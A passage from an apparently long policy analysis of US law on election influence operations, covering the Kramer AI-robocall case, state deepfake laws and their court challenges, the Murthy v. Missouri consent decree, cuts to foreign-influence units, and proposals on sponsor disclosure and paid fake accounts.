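New Hampshire charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him of all 22 on June 13, 2025. Jurors don't explain their verdicts, but the case was harder to prosecute because the national party hadn't sanctioned the primary and Biden was not on the ballot (he won through write-in votes). Kramer's lawyers argued that the contest was only a straw poll and that Biden wasn't a declared candidate in it.

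In the League's civil suit, a federal court found that Kramer had violated the Voting Rights Act, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act and two state laws. It awarded damages to three voters and banned him nationwide from similar robocalls. The judgment gives little guidance for other cases because Kramer never appeared in court and the judge ruled by default, without hearing a defense. The League nevertheless calls it a critical precedent. Two companies that had helped to send the calls settled, acknowledging in a consent judgment that the message "had the potential to intimidate voters", according to another League statement.

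Prosecutors also lost a comparable case about social media. In 2016 Douglass Mackey, posting under a pseudonym, shared images that falsely told Hillary Clinton's supporters they could vote by text message. A jury convicted him in 2023 of conspiring to deprive people of their right to vote. In July 2025 a federal appeals court overturned the conviction because prosecutors hadn't proved that he had agreed with anyone else to do it. The conspiracy law doesn't cover someone who acts alone, as Mackey may have.

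Unlike social media companies, phone companies keep records of who handed them each call and must by law check their callers. State investigators used those records to trace the robocall to a Texas company in a little over two weeks. After more than two years, nobody has publicly identified the people behind the fake conservatives on X. Kramer could have posted the same recording from a fake account on X without breaking any of the telephone rules.

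### State deepfake laws and the courts

By July 2026, 31 states had laws on AI-generated election content, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*. Most require a label, and many apply only in the 90 days before a vote. Colorado also requires the file's metadata to name the AI tool. Maryland, Minnesota, Oregon and Texas ban deceptive deepfakes of candidates even with a label. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, identifies a third group of states, including Virginia, where people can sue over the use of their likeness much as they would over a trademark.

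Most of the courts that have ruled so far have sided with the challengers.

| Law | What it restricts | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | Deceptive digital depictions of candidates, officials or voting equipment | Struck down, August 2025; the state appealed |
| California AB 2655 | Made large platforms take down candidate deepfakes that users report | Struck down, August 2025 |
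| Hawaii Act 191 | Deceptive ads that could harm a candidate or change votes | Struck down, January 2026 |
| Montana's 2025 law | Unlabeled deepfakes within 60 days of voting | Blocked in September 2026, for the plaintiffs only |
| Minnesota's 2023 law | Deepfakes meant to hurt a candidate or influence an election | In force as of February 2026 |

The fullest reasoning is in Judge John Mendez's ruling on AB 2839, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). The lead plaintiff, Christopher Kohls, had published a parody ad with an AI version of Kamala Harris's voice. Mendez found that the law singled out speech by topic. He also found that it favored one viewpoint, because it punished deepfakes that harmed a candidate but not ones that helped, and that it was stricter with people like Kohls than with broadcasters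 or candidates who post deepfakes of themselves.

Any of these features triggers strict scrutiny, which requires a state to use the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest. Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest and cited the Biden robocall as an example of the danger. But he found that the state had not shown that defamation suits, fact-checking or its own public education campaigns would fail. He also objected that almost anyone who received a deepfake could sue over it, even if it had not harmed them. California appealed, and both sides had filed their main briefs by March 2026, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a page by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

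Mendez suggested narrower rules that might survive. A state could punish false statements about the time, place or manner of voting, or false speech that actually interferes with voters or intimidates them. It could also allow only candidates who were harmed to sue. The first rule would probably cover the robocall and would certainly cover Mackey's images.

The Montana case suggests that label requirements are also vulnerable to First Amendment challenges. Montana's law exempted satire and allowed deepfakes that carried a disclaimer. Accountability in State Government, a group run by a former legislator, mailed doctored pictures of politicians holding pride flags. *Montana's anti-deepfakes law just hit a First Amendment roadblock* (Ibrahim, 2026) reported that the state's election commissioner dismissed complaints about the mailers because they were obviously satire, but that Judge Susan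 Watters still found that the law probably violated the First Amendment. The order protects only the group and its founder, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026), so Montana can still enforce the law against everyone else.

Minnesota has so far won two rulings on its political deepfake ban on procedural grounds, but neither decided whether the ban is constitutional. An appeals court left the law in place because the legislator who challenged it had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). A judge also rejected one of X's claims because the company hadn't shown that it was likely to break the law itself.

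These laws would do little against influence operations even if courts upheld them all. The plaintiffs in California and Montana published openly, and the fake conservatives on X didn't need to clone a candidate. In most states, the candidate's remedy is to sue whoever paid for the ad, which doesn't help if nobody knows who that is.

A California law comes closer to covering these operations. Since 2019 it has forbidden people to use a bot that misleads Californians about its artificial identity in order to influence their vote. The X network may have broken this law whenever one of its accounts replied to someone in the state, although Norden thinks the network probably broke no laws. But the law applies only to accounts that run almost entirely on their own, so it wouldn't cover an employee who pastes ChatGPT's comments by hand, as Comm&Sense's staff may have done. Officials would also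 have to find the operator before they could enforce the law.

Federal law adds very little. The Federal Election Commission declined in 2024 to write new rules on AI, and only clarified that its existing ban on misrepresentation applies whatever the technology. That ban mainly bars candidates and their agents from falsely speaking for an opponent, so it doesn't cover an independent group or a marketing firm unless the firm is raising money under false pretenses. Senator Adam Schiff has reintroduced a bill on political deepfakes, but it doesn't address networks of fake accounts.

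The Trump administration wants fewer state AI laws. In January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge them, and The Regulatory Review counts bot disclosure laws among the task force's possible targets. In March a White House framework recommended against creating a new federal body to regulate AI. Some Republicans in Congress have also tried to override state laws, according to Public Citizen's *30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*. If they succeed without passing a federal replacement, state laws on bot disclosure and deepfakes could disappear.

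### Talking to the platforms

Even if the government can't punish someone for running an influence operation, it might still tell platforms what it knows. In 2022 Missouri, Louisiana and several social media users sued the Biden administration, alleging that officials had pressured platforms to suppress posts about COVID-19 and elections. A district judge and then an appeals court restricted officials' contacts with the companies.

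In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court reversed that decision 6–3 because the plaintiffs lacked standing. They had not shown that pressure from a particular official had caused a platform to restrict their posts, or that this was likely to happen to them again. The majority noted that the platforms often acted on their own judgment and had started restricting some of this content before the contacts at issue. The Court did not decide whether any official had violated the First Amendment. The three dissenting justices thought at least one plaintiff had standing and would probably win. A month earlier, in *NRA v. Vullo*, a unanimous Court confirmed that officials may try to persuade a private company but may not coerce it into suppressing speech.

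The two states and the Trump administration settled the rest of the case in March 2026. Their consent decree bars the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the cybersecurity agency CISA from threatening social media companies with punishment to make them remove or reduce protected speech. The agencies also may not "unilaterally direct or veto" moderation decisions, according to the Louisiana Attorney General's *Victory for free speech in Louisiana!*. The decree lasts 10 years and covers five platforms, but it protects only the plaintiffs' accounts and the official posts of the two states' officials, according to Particle News' *Federal consent decree bars three agencies from coercing major platforms*. The government didn't admit wrongdoing.

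The decree still allows the government to help platforms counter influence operations. It "does not extend to providing Social-Media Companies with information" that they may use as they wish, as quoted in the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*. CISA could still tell Facebook about a covert network, foreign or domestic, as long as it made no threat. The decree doesn't bind the FBI.

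The agencies had already largely stopped coordinating with platforms on removals around mid-2023, partly because of lawsuits like this one, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Inside America's next information war*.

### Cuts to the units that watched foreign operations

Since January 2025 the administration has cut units that countered foreign influence operations. Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in a February 2025 memo, giving "risks of further weaponization" as one reason. The same month, CISA put on leave employees who had worked on election disinformation. In April, Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the office that had replaced the Global Engagement Center, whose legal authority Congress had allowed to expire in December 2024. Rubio said the office had spent millions to "actively silence and censor the voices of Americans".

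The intelligence director's office followed in August 2025, moving the work of its Foreign Malign Influence Center to two other units. It argued that the center was redundant and had infringed Americans' rights when it coordinated with social media firms. A spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that the country's ability to counter foreign influence "has never been stronger". The office did not say whether anyone still held the post of election threats executive, the official who coordinates the spy agencies' work on election interference.

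The censorship argument has some basis. During the 2020 election, CISA sent platforms complaints it had received about posts by ordinary Americans. In 2021 it expanded its foreign influence team's work to cover false information from any source. That team had moved closest to covering domestic speech, and CISA is the only security agency bound by the consent decree.

Even government work limited to foreign threats can lead to mistakes about domestic speech. Before the 2020 election, the FBI warned platforms to expect leaks of hacked material from Russia. When the *New York Post* published a story based on files from Hunter Biden's laptop, Twitter blocked links to it and Facebook limited its spread. The files had not come from a Russian operation. Officials in Romania similarly mistook the Liberal Party's influencer campaign for a Russian one.

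These examples support stricter rules about what officials may tell platforms, and perhaps about how certain they must be before doing so. They are a weaker reason to close units that collected intelligence on foreign governments. The FBI task force left decisions about posts to the companies, and the Court in *Murthy* did not find that the task force had coerced anyone. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, called the reorganization of the intelligence center "ill-advised" and argued that America was letting its adversaries win.

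Some critics accept part of the government's case. *The Last Undefended Perimeter*, a Cipher Brief opinion piece by a former intelligence officer, grants that this work raises legitimate constitutional questions. It proposes a successor unit that would identify synthetic content aimed at Americans from abroad but never judge what is true. That unit would be easier to defend in court than CISA's broader team, but its mandate would exclude domestic operations.

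The administration's preferred remedy is open debate. When the Justice Department settled a related suit by the writer Alex Berenson in May 2026, the head of its Civil Rights Division, Harmeet Dhillon, recommended responding to disliked speech with "more speech" (Justice Department (2026)). That advice works poorly against covert campaigns, because opponents can't respond to a campaign they haven't noticed.

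### Proposals that regulate conduct

Several proposals would apply to foreign and domestic operators alike, without asking officials to judge what is true.

Sponsor disclosure has the strongest legal support, because the Supreme Court upheld it for election ads in *Citizens United*. The Honest Ads Act, first introduced in 2017 but never passed, would extend broadcast-style disclosure to more online ads and make large platforms keep public archives of them. It would help with hidden advertisers like those in Hungary, but not with unpaid replies from fake accounts. Existing federal disclaimer rules also don't cover those replies, because the only online messages they cover are ones that someone pays to place on another person's site or app.

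To cover fake supporters, a disclosure rule would have to apply to payments for the labor behind them. It could require campaigns and political groups to report subcontractors as well as the firms they pay directly. Such a rule may inform even sponsors, since Leading the Future said it didn't know that its vendor had used the fake news site Acutus. Congress would have to set the minimum reportable payment high enough to exempt someone like McIntyre.

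Legislators should also put the duty to disclose on the sponsor instead of the publisher. After the Russian campaign of 2016, Maryland required websites, including newspapers' sites, to publish details about the political ads they carried. In 2019, a federal appeals court blocked the law for the newspapers that had sued. The court pointed out that Russia's operatives had relied mainly on unpaid posts, which the law didn't cover.

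Another idea is to ban paid fake accounts. One commercial model is a Federal Trade Commission rule that, since October 2024, has banned the sale and purchase of fake followers and views, but only if they serve to misrepresent someone's influence for a commercial purpose. An American company that sold fake followers to both shops and politicians could already be liable for its sales to the shops.

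Extending the ban to politics would raise the First Amendment problem again, because a law against paying for fake political supporters would single out political speech. A court would probably apply strict scrutiny, as Mendez did. A general ban on paying someone to run several accounts as different people, whatever the accounts post about, would be easier to defend. It would not cover a single pseudonymous account, and it would have covered Rally Forge's paid teenagers only if they used invented identities or several accounts each. It would also miss volunteers and anyone who could hide the payment.

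Labels for automated accounts are easier to require but also easier to ignore. The Regulatory Review cites a study that recommends mandatory bot labels, transparency duties for platforms and pre-election warnings to voters about manipulation. An honest company would label its bots, but the people who ran the fake conservatives almost certainly would not have.

Access to platform data would make every other rule easier to enforce. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bipartisan Senate bill, would make large platforms share data with approved researchers. The EU's Digital Services Act already provides such access, but US law has no equivalent. In October 2025, members of Congress had to write to the platforms to ask how common bots were.

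Requiring platforms to share data also carries legal risks. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making platforms report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. A requirement to share records of account activity should stand a better chance, because those records are facts rather than opinions. Privacy is a harder problem, since the device and login data that best reveal a covert network can also identify a dissident.

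Even with that data, researchers usually couldn't tell who had hired a network's operators. Contracts and bank records could show who did, but prosecutors can obtain those only if a law gives them grounds to investigate.
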